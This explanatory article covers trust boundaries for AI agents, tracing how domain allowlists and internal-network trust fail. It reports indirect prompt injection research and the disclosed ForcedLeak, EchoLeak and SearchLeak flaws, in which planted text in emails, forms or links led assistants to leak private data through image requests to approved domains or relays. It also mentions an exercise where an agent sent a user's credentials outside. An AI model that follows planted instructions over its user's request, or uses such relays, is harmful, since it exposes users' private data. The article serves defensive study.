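# Trust boundaries for AI agents acting on users' behalf: how allowlists and internal-network trust fail

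## What does it mean to trust a domain or a network?

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and where something should check them. A company has many, including the server that receives mail from outside, the firewall between the office and the internet, and the browser that runs a website's code on an employee's laptop. Judging every request individually is slow, and often nobody knows how to do it, so engineers have relied on two shortcuts for decades. The first is to allow any request headed for a domain (the readable name of a site) on an approved list. The second is to answer any request that comes from inside the company's own network.

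AI agents strain both. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as reading mail, opening pages or sending requests. The model itself only produces text. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details (search the mailbox, messages since Monday). Ordinary software around the model then runs the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The call uses delegated authority, meaning the access an agent has because a user let it act for them.

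Suppose an employee has an assistant of this kind. It can read her mailbox and the company wiki, and it can fetch web pages from approved domains, including those of the company's regular suppliers. She asks it to summarise the week's supplier emails, one of which was written by a stranger. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens the messages, looks up a part number on the wiki, fetches a supplier's delivery page and writes the summary.

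Every check passes. The mail server gets a valid login, the wiki gets a request from inside the network, and the fetch goes to a domain on the allowlist. These checks would also pass if the assistant had acted on something in the stranger's email instead of the employee's request. A model may read text as data and then follow it as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

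### What the shortcuts take for granted

An allowlist specifies the destinations, commands or sources that a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. Older documents call it a "whitelist". Internal-network trust means accepting a request because of where it comes from, such as the company network or the same machine. Both treat something as safe based on a name or an address, which is easy to check. That conclusion depends on three inferences that people seldom write down.

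The inference about ownership is that the name or address still belongs to the party that whoever wrote the rule had in mind. Companies rent domain names, and when a company stops paying, somebody else can register the name. CircleID's *Trust and Insecurity* (2023) imagines a children's sweets site whose name expires and passes to a bad actor. The rule that trusts the site is then wrong, although nobody has changed the rule or the software. Roth, Barron and colleagues found the same problem in real lists. In *Complex Security Policy*, they used the Internet Archive to follow the lists that 10,000 highly ranked domains had published over the years. Even lists that looked secure were vulnerable, because they included expired names and typing errors that had never belonged to the intended party.

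Trusting an address also assumes that everything there comes from that party. This was roughly true of a company's brochure site in 1995, but it is not true of a shop that publishes customer reviews or a service that hosts other people's files. The employee's inbox is an extreme case, because outsiders wrote much of what is in it even though it belongs to her and sits on her company's server.

The last inference is that whoever sends a request means to send it. Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher then at AT&T, pointed out in *Distributed Firewalls* (1999) that a firewall cannot determine with certainty "what a host intends" and has to rely on the outward features of the traffic. Firewalls of the time sometimes let a packet in because a marker in its header identified it as part of a conversation that someone inside had presumably started, and attackers forged that marker. Bellovin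 proposed moving the decision to the destination machine, which keeps track of the conversations it has started.

Each of these inferences can fail while the others hold. A company can keep its domain registered and still host a stranger's file on it. The right machine can request a harmless page from the right server without the user having wanted it.

### Approved domains on the web

The best measurements of how well domain allowlists work come from web browsers and predate AI assistants by years. A website can give the browser a content security policy (CSP), which lists the domains its pages may load content from. Its main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, an attack in which an outsider gets their own script into someone else's page. Browsers keep one site's scripts away from another site's data, but they treat a script inside the page as the site's own. With a CSP in place, the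 browser should refuse any script that does not come from a listed domain.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured how often that worked. The four researchers worked at Google and used its search index, which then held about 106 billion pages. About 1.7 million hosts sent a policy. Many of the policies were copies (about a million of the hosts ran one of five e-commerce applications), so the researchers merged the duplicates, which left 26,011 distinct policies. They then tested each one automatically for known faults.

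In 75.81% of the distinct policies, the script list included at least one domain from which an attacker could get a script of their choosing to run. This figure is more relevant to trust in domains than the headline result, which was that 94.72% of the policies gave no protection against injected scripts. The headline result is often quoted against allowlists, but it should not be, because much of it has nothing to do with domains. In 84.38% of the policies, the site had switched on unsafe-inline, a setting that lets the browser run scripts written directly into the page and so defeats the policy's purpose whatever the list contains. There is heavy overlap between the policies with unsafe-inline and those with an exploitable domain.

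Weichselbaum and colleagues picked out 2,437 strict policies, which had no unsafe-inline and no wildcard that admitted every host. These are a fairer test of the idea because the sites using them had taken care. An attacker could still bypass 51.05% of these policies, and 41.65% had an unsafe domain on the list. The researchers regarded their counts of insecure lists as a lower bound because their automated search covered only a few of the ways a domain can be unsafe.

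| Policies tested | Number | Unsafe domain on the list | Bypassable for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to stop script injection | 22,425 | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict policies among these | 2,437 | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The unsafe domains were well known and still under their owners' control. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often for scripts, 12 were enough on their own to defeat a policy, and two more were enough in combination with another common setting. Google owned several of the domains that defeated the most policies. Sites were right about who owned these domains but wrong to infer that all their content was safe. CSP assumes that a listed domain serves only safe content, but a large domain serves many kinds of content. Some domains hosted services whose output an outsider could shape. Others hosted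 AngularJS, a popular programming library that would carry out instructions it found in a page.

Such a service did the domain's owner no harm, and became a security hole only when another site put the domain on its list. The people who decide what a listed domain serves are not the people who wrote the list, and may not know it exists. The risk grows with the length of the list. The median policy listed 12 hosts and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were still quite safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies at the median length.

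They proposed a policy that approves scripts by a nonce instead of by the domain that hosts them. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a new, unguessable value and puts it in the policy and on every script the page is meant to run. The browser runs only the scripts whose value matches. An injected script fails, even if it is hosted on a reputable domain, because its author could not have known the value.

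Ten years on, the remedy works where sites use it, but most don't. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year before. Among policies with rules for scripts, about 20% used nonces and 92% still contained unsafe-inline, though browsers ignore that setting in some policies that also use nonces. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) counted 170,057 policies in June 2026 and found unsafe-inline in 46.8%. The gap between 92% and 46.8% is smaller than it looks because Report URI's figure is a share of all policies, including the many with no rules for scripts. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* credits Google's move to CSP with a fall in cross-site scripting from 30% of the company's bug-bounty payouts in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Report URI sells CSP monitoring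 and the share can also fall if payouts for other kinds of bug grow.

The employee's assistant also has a list of approved domains, but this list is a form of egress control, a rule enforced outside the model that limits which network requests can leave. A browser runs the scripts it loads, whereas an assistant is meant only to read the pages it fetches, so the 2016 percentages don't directly measure how many agents' lists fail. The reason the browser lists failed still applies to agents, though. Whoever approves a supplier's domain vouches for everything it serves, now and later, without being able to know what that is.

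### Why companies built walls

Internal-network trust has a longer history. An internal network connects an organisation's machines and services behind a firewall that leaves only a few guarded ways in from the internet. This approach is called perimeter security. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare it to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one heavily guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate has ready access to what is inside.

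The people who built firewalls had good reasons. Most software had exploitable bugs, and no one could fix all of it. Bellovin counted 13 security advisories in 1998 from CERT, the main American clearing house for such warnings, and nine of them concerned buffer overflows, a programming mistake that encryption and passwords do nothing to prevent. A firewall kept hostile connections away from the buggy programs. It ran little code itself, so it had fewer bugs, and a company could have experts look after it. It also gave administrators one place to set policy for everybody. In *Firewalls*, a set of lecture slides that reuses pages from a talk he gave in 1994, Bellovin calls firewalls "a network response to a host security problem", and they were never meant to show that the people inside were honest.

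The sample rules in those slides restrict incoming traffic much more than outgoing traffic. Incoming connections may reach the mail gateway, the web server and very little else, and the last rule blocks whatever the earlier rules have not allowed, a policy called default-deny. Outgoing web traffic may go almost anywhere. These rules are sensible for a company worried about intruders, but they offer little protection against something already inside the network that sends data out.

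People have doubted network perimeters for nearly as long as they have built them. In *Design of a Secure Gateway*, William Cheswick of AT&T Bell Labs described his company's defences as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". He was thinking of a near miss with a worm that was spreading across the internet. If it had infected AT&T's gateway machine, it could have spread to the computers inside. It could also have entered through a second, unguarded link to the outside, but only a few machines at the far end had a record of that link, and their operators happened to shut them down before the worm could cross.

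Bellovin argues in his slides that a firewall is effective only if all traffic goes through it, the machines behind it share roughly the same security needs, and everything inside is good while everything outside is bad or at least untrusted. By the time of the lecture, some 25 years after the original talk, he thought none of these conditions held. A large company had hundreds or thousands of links that bypassed the firewall, people carried laptops and phones in and out, and with so many machines inside, some were very likely to be infected on any given day. He thought firewalls still suited a small department, or a printer that cannot protect itself.

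### What zero trust asks of a request

Google went further and abandoned the privileged network. According to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the company began to rethink its architecture after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer, who worked on the resulting project, wrote that companies should assume an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Google put its internal applications on the internet, behind a gateway that checks everyone the same way wherever they are.

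In Google's worked example, an engineer wants to open the company's code-review tool. Her laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a machine Google manages. The gateway has not yet identified the user, so it sends her to a sign-on page, where she gives a password and a second proof of identity and gets a short-lived token. The gateway then confirms that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that both she and the laptop currently have a high enough trust level for this tool. It repeats these checks on every request and refuses the request if any check fails. The same checks apply when she connects from her desk at Google, and being there does not raise her trust level.

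A device's trust level changes with what is known about it. In *BeyondCorp*, a follow-up on how Google rolled the system out, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) explain that a laptop missing some minor updates loses access to some applications, one with a reported virus may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one can lose all access. They also report difficulties. Google had to correlate data from more than 15 sources to know what devices it had, typing errors in the inventory locked people out, and as exceptions accumulated it became harder to explain to employees why the system had denied them access.

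This approach was already called zero trust, a term John Kindervag had coined at the research firm Forrester. Its standard statement is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Zero Trust Architecture* explains the problem using an airport, where passengers go through one security check and everyone in the gate area is then considered safe. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible by moving the check close to what it protects.

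In their account, a request for a company resource has to meet these requirements:

- The requester proves its identity, and so does the device. Being on the company's network proves nothing.
- The permission covers this resource only, with the least access that the task needs. Having got into the wiki is no argument for getting into payroll.
- The decision takes account of current conditions, such as the state of the device, the time, and whether the behaviour departs from the usual pattern.
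- The connection is as secure inside the building as it would be outside, and the system may check again while the session lasts.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but their tenets grant access per session and allow the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". They also call the tenets an ideal that a given organisation may not reach, and they expected most companies to combine zero trust with perimeter security for some time. Zero trust is still practicable, as NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products.

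The employee's assistant signs in as her, from a laptop that the company manages and has patched. It requests her own mail and wiki pages she is allowed to read, on a Friday afternoon, when she usually does this. Zero trust would stop an intruder who had only got onto the office network, but it would allow these requests because its checks establish who is asking and what they may access, and the stranger's email changes neither.

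Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in a short passage on software agents that manage network security. They warned that an attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into "performing some task on behalf of the attacker". Security researchers call a program in that position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate access and someone without that access gets the program to use it for them. In 2020 this was a theoretical worry about a few administrative tools, and part of the concern was that such tools often sign in with a simple key where a human would need a second proof of identity. Stronger sign-in would not help the employee, because the assistant really is the program it claims to be. Bellovin's old answer was to leave the decision to the sending machine, where the intent was supposed to be known. That would not help either, because the sending machine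 is now running a model that has just read a stranger's email and may be following instructions in it.

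## How does a stranger's text come to act with the user's authority?

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Norm Hardy tells it as a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers ran the compiler on their own code and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in a system directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write any file in that directory.

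The same directory held the billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct at first, and became wrong when the engineers added the licence for an unrelated purpose. The obvious repairs don't work. Refusing every file outside the customer's directory would break legitimate uses. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but the billing file's directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

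According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler ran with two sets of authority: the customer's and, through the licence, Tymshare's. It needed the licence only for the statistics, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that applies to every request a program makes, regardless of who prompted it. Lecturers at UT Austin still teach Hardy's compiler as an example of a program with too much ambient authority.

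Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, so that a request made for the customer would fail if the customer lacked access. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records.

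### What the assistant carries

AI agents acquire ambient authority because it is the easiest way to make them useful. When the employee from the supplier example logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. An agent working in that browser is therefore logged in to the same sites she is. It can also do most of what she can do there. Anthropic lists opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files as actions such an agent can take.

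Mail and calendar services usually work with access tokens. When the employee clicks a button to approve the assistant, the service issues a string of characters that proves she approved it. These tokens often grant broad access. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes software that connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. The software's token let an agent read anything in the repositories the user had authorised, without asking about individual files. Programs on the employee's laptop don't need a token to read her files. They run under her account, so they can usually open whatever she can.

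The model need not handle any of these credentials, because the software that runs its tool calls attaches the token. This keeps the token out of the model's text, but it also means the software attaches the user's authority to any well-formed call, whatever led the model to write it. Developers can issue narrower tokens. They disagree about whose identity an agent should present.

### One stream for instructions and data

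A language model takes in a single sequence of text. The software behind the employee's assistant builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, her request and the result of every tool call so far. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also text, and their effect on the model depends on its training.

Older software can keep commands and data apart. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate inputs, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no second input for data. Maloyan and Namiot write that these models process instructions and data "through the same neural pathway".

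A blanket rule against following instructions in documents would not be much use, because people ask assistants to do things like carry out the requests in a colleague's email or set up a project by following its documentation. The model has to infer from the text alone which instructions the user would want it to follow.

Maloyan and Namiot cite a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, for the idea of indirect prompt injection, as does *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, an attacker who never communicates with the model leaves text in something it will read on somebody else's behalf. The user doesn't write that text and usually doesn't see it. Assistants in 2023 mostly chatted and suggested code. Maloyan and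 Namiot date assistants that open files, run commands and browse the web from 2024. With those tools, a planted sentence could make an assistant take harmful actions as well as give a bad answer. Disclosed cases have since shown that indirect injection works on real products.

In the supplier example, the mailbox search adds the week's emails to this sequence, including the stranger's. Suppose the stranger's email contains a sentence that reads like part of the task. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction rather than as material to summarise, it writes a tool call that the employee never asked for. The software checks that the call names a real tool and has the right format, then attaches her token and runs it, as it did for the search, so the service receives a valid request in her name.

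The stranger only needed to be able to email the user. Hardy's customer had to run the compiler himself, but here the attacker waits for the victim to start the program. The fix for the compiler is also harder to apply here. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output from separate pieces of code, so an engineer could specify which authority each should use. A model's tool call includes no record of which sentence in the model's input led to it, although some researchers propose adding one by labelling data by source.

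### The same text in different places

Whether a model follows a planted instruction depends partly on where the instruction appears. Guo and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research and several universities, studied this in October 2026 by placing the same text in different parts of an agent's environment. They built three test environments, for coding, everyday tool use (mail, calendars, banking, travel) and office workflows. Together, these had 30 ordinary tasks, 24 unwanted goals and 36 places where a stranger's text might appear, including source code, data files, project documentation, web pages, customer reviews, emails, calendar entries, shared documents, chat messages and wiki pages. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, and used scripts rather than another AI model to check whether it had carried out the unwanted goal.

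The clearest result comes from coding, where an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed a stranger's instructions 2.6 times as often, on average, when they were in a documentation file (a README or a to-do list) as when they were in a code or data file. The difference varied widely by request. The agent complied with an instruction to list every file in the project in 86% of runs when it was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file. It never complied with an instruction to delete a sensitive system file, wherever the instruction was. Placement seems to have mattered most for requests that could pass for ordinary project work.

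Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, because agents behave as if they trusted some regions of their surroundings more than others. They did not look inside the models to find out why. One plausible reason is that a project's real instructions are usually in its documentation, so a model learns to act on what it finds there. If so, the model acts on text because of where it appears, which is a version of the inference that undermined the browser allowlists. A file's role in a project doesn't show who wrote a particular sentence in it.

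The evidence outside coding is weaker. In the tool-use tests, the older GPT-4o followed instructions in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, and instructions in emails 19% to 36% of the time. In the workflow tests, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in GitHub comments and Slack messages more often than those in wiki pages and Jira tickets. But in 1,440 runs of one workflow task that varied the agent's reading order, the rates ranged only from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack, and the margins of error overlapped.

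Position within a document also mattered in some tests. GPT-4o complied with 51.2% of texts at the end of a document and 39.5% at the start, perhaps because the end is closer to where the model acts. For GPT-5.4 in coding, the rates were nearly the same, at 13.0% and 12.6%.

Nor is there one list of dangerous places that would suit every agent. GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of place:

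| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

These figures are the shares of planted texts that each model followed after reading them. Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 and the Claude models as "near-immune". These models comply so rarely that the placement of the text can make little difference.

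When attacks failed in the tool-use tests, GPT-4o ignored the text in 81.3% of cases and explicitly rejected it in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 rejected it in 33.2% and ignored it in the rest. Ignoring the text protects the user on that occasion, but she doesn't learn of the attempted attack.

### Can training make the model the boundary?

Models already respond differently depending on where an instruction comes from. When Guo and colleagues ended the user's own prompt with an instruction to copy a sensitive system file, GPT-5.4 complied every time. It complied in 17% of runs when the instruction was in the README and in 2% when it was in a code file.

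Developers train models to make this distinction. Maloyan and Namiot describe a method called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text returned by tools last. Developers train the model on examples where these levels conflict, favouring responses that follow the higher one. If this always worked, the model would itself be a trust boundary, and the employee could safely let her assistant read anything.

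AI companies publish their measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder reported the Anthropic figures below. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported the OpenAI figures. The 97.13% in Cross's title is a robustness score, so the failure rate is 2.87%.

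| Model (2026) | Setting | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
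| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% | Cross |

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The table doesn't describe the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies released newer models in November, which are covered in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

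PromptArmor, an AI security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built around long business tasks, is the only known benchmark to get any attack past Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's current generation. PromptArmor has an interest in finding vulnerabilities. If its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists other published tests but isn't immune, and it is much more resistant than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Guo and colleagues tested.

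The tests behind the figures in the table differ too much to rank the companies. Even a single model can look safe or unsafe depending on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

Some of the resistance also comes from safeguards outside the model. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and 0.5% succeeded once Anthropic added the safeguards it uses in its products. In earlier tests that allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A developer who builds an agent on the model without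 these safeguards may not get the lower rate.

Training has nonetheless made models much more resistant to injection in a short time. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety tests were in resistance to injection, and the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Attackers can improve too. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested published defences against adaptive attackers, who studied each defence and kept revising their attempts. According to Maloyan and Namiot's summary, the defences had reported stopping nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attackers got past every one, usually in most of their attempts. Many of those defences were filters added to older models, so the result doesn't refute the 2026 figures, some of which come from adaptive tests. But it shows that a low attack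 success rate means little if the tester used only attacks that the defender already knew. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 relied on such known attacks. By August, OpenAI was using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack, whose direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time.

The near-immune results in Guo and colleagues' table come from one fixed attack text. The researchers also trained a model to write its own attack texts, using only GPT-4o for practice, and then tested it on a newer model, GPT-5.4, in 30 new cases. The attacking model succeeded in a third of them, whereas three standard attack texts in the same places never succeeded. The researchers didn't report the same test on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, which might have resisted it. But test results depend on the attacker's skill, and a success rate of zero means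 that these attackers failed within the attempts they had. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### What a low failure rate adds up to

These rates apply only to documents that contain an attack, and most documents don't. Suppose that the employee's assistant reads 10,000 documents a year and that one in a thousand contains an attack about as good as those in OpenAI's tests. (The one in a thousand is invented for the sake of the arithmetic.) The assistant then meets ten attacks a year. If each succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attacks succeeds is

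1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 25% after ten attacks and about 95% after a hundred. At a failure rate of 0.1%, those chances would be about 1% and 9.5%, so a very good model could protect one employee for years. But a company with 1,000 assistants, each attacked ten times a year, would face 10,000 attacks and should expect about 287 to succeed at the higher rate and ten at the lower.

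Repeated attacks on a model are not independent, because the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of the next. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 show this. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth attempt and near certainty well before the 200th. The measured figure at the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried, so the formula that assumes independence probably overstates the risk to one assistant that faces the same kind of attack repeatedly.

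The company can expect 287 successful attacks whether or not the attempts are independent, but independence affects whether the successes are spread out or come together. All 1,000 copies of the assistant run on one model, so a text that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others, and a single email sent to everybody may cause many failures at once. People reasonably argue that human assistants also fall for forged emails and that companies survive it, but employees differ more in how they read an email than copies of one model do.

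A success in these tests means the model carried out the attacker's goal in a test environment. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. The harm to the employee would depend on what her token permits and where the assistant can send what it has read.

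## How have lists of approved domains let data out?

When a browser loads a picture from a website, it sends the site a request that includes the picture's full web address. An address can contain almost any text, so one that includes part of a private email delivers that part to whoever runs the server, even if no picture comes back. If the assistant in the supplier example put such a picture in its summary, the employee's browser would send the request without any action from her, as soon as it displayed the page.

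A content security policy can limit this, because it can list approved domains for images as well as for scripts. Companies that build assistants now rely on these policies to stop private data from leaking as well as to block hostile scripts, and a list that does one well may do the other badly. Agents that run code usually have a separate list, which the software around them enforces on outgoing requests.

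Lists of approved domains do prevent some leaks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ordinary-looking instructions. These included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A rule against unapproved destinations would have blocked the request whatever the model did. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access work in that situation.

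In the cases below, researchers got data out despite a list of approved domains. The companies have since fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. Nobody has reported a theft through any of them, but a theft would be hard to spot. Anthropic points out that when injected text leads an agent to send data by a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### An approved name can outlive its owner

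Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and sales, and Salesforce's Agentforce agents answer employees' questions about those records. Strangers write some of the records through Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves whatever visitors type into an enquiry form on a company's website. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that when an employee asked an agent about an enquiry, the agent would follow instructions written in it.

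Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak. Salesforce's content security policy should have kept the data in, because it let the browser load images only from approved domains. But Salesforce had let its registration of one of those domains lapse, and anyone could then buy it for as little as $5, The Hacker News (2025) reported. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about many such flaws, Noma's researchers registered the domain themselves and recorded the leaked data on their own server, so no attacker owned the domain when Noma found it.

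Despite its title, SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a demonstration in which the agent collected email addresses from customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, a real attacker could have taken contact details, information about pending sales and internal communications. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

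Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the main fix to 8 September and public disclosure to 25 September.

Salesforce regained control of the domain, corrected its policy and began to enforce a list called Trusted URLs. It blocks any outside address that an agent generates or calls unless an administrator has approved it, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains. This can interrupt ordinary work, such as linking to another company's documentation. Salesforce has taken the same approach with a newer agent. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the agent removes web addresses by default, and a customer has to list any outside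 source they connect, such as Google Drive, as trusted.

Trusted URLs is still a list of approved names, but it is better than the browser's list because Salesforce's own services enforce it on the agent's output, and it covers links an employee might click as well as images that load automatically. However, an administrator can approve a supplier's domain that the supplier later gives up. Roth and colleagues had already found expired names on browser lists. The only remedy is to keep checking who owns each name while it stays on the list.

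### An approved service can fetch things for strangers

Itay Ravia, head of the research team Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his team had disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot three months earlier. The injections have a lot in common, but the flaws need different repairs. Renewing a domain registration would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Microsoft had never lost the approved domain that the attack used.

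Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files that its user can open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study of a flaw in Copilot by Reddy and Gujral (2025). A stranger could attack one of these businesses just by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and put private data in the address of an image in its answer. The browser then requested the image without any click from the employee. Ravia (2025) called the general technique an "LLM Scope Violation" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

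Microsoft had several defences against this, including a classifier that looked for injected instructions and a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Aim Labs got past both but still faced the content security policy, which stopped the browser from loading images from domains that weren't approved.

The approved list included Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service. Teams had a preview service that would fetch a web address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the stranger's server. A content security policy controls what the browser requests, not what one server requests from another. Aim Labs had also looked at SharePoint, another approved Microsoft service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

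Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft made some initial changes in April and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. The official record, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. They still call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use.

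They also describe some of Microsoft's changes. Copilot began removing certain links and embedded images from material that came from outside the company, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for a stranger's text to produce an image that leaks data, but they don't show which other approved services would fetch a web address at anyone's request.

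Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company, describes a flaw that let data out through Bing, an approved domain. The attack targeted the search tool in the business version of Copilot. It began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page, but Copilot treated the search text inside the link as instructions. A safeguard that should have made images in the answer harmless took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already sent an image request to Bing. Bing has an image-search feature that retrieves the picture a user asks about, so its server then contacted the attacker's server.

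SearchLeak exposed emails, calendar entries and any company files that the victim could open. Varonis's demonstration extracted only an email's subject line, but some services put sign-in codes there. Willison (2026) describes a similar risk with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different agent, which could send messages that loaded images from outside sites when the user opened them. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that need no further sign-in, so leaking one short link could give a stranger the whole file.

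Teams and Bing both fetch content in normal use, Teams to preview a linked page and Bing to examine an image for an image search. Weichselbaum and colleagues had found the same pattern in browser lists, but the people who wrote those lists seldom ran the services on them. Microsoft both wrote its list and ran the services, and it still approved two relays. A large company's domains are probably too varied for common ownership to be much of a safeguard.

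Varonis recommends that companies review their lists for any domain that fetches URLs that users supply. That is sensible, but it requires whoever keeps the list to know every feature of every approved service, including any added later.

### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

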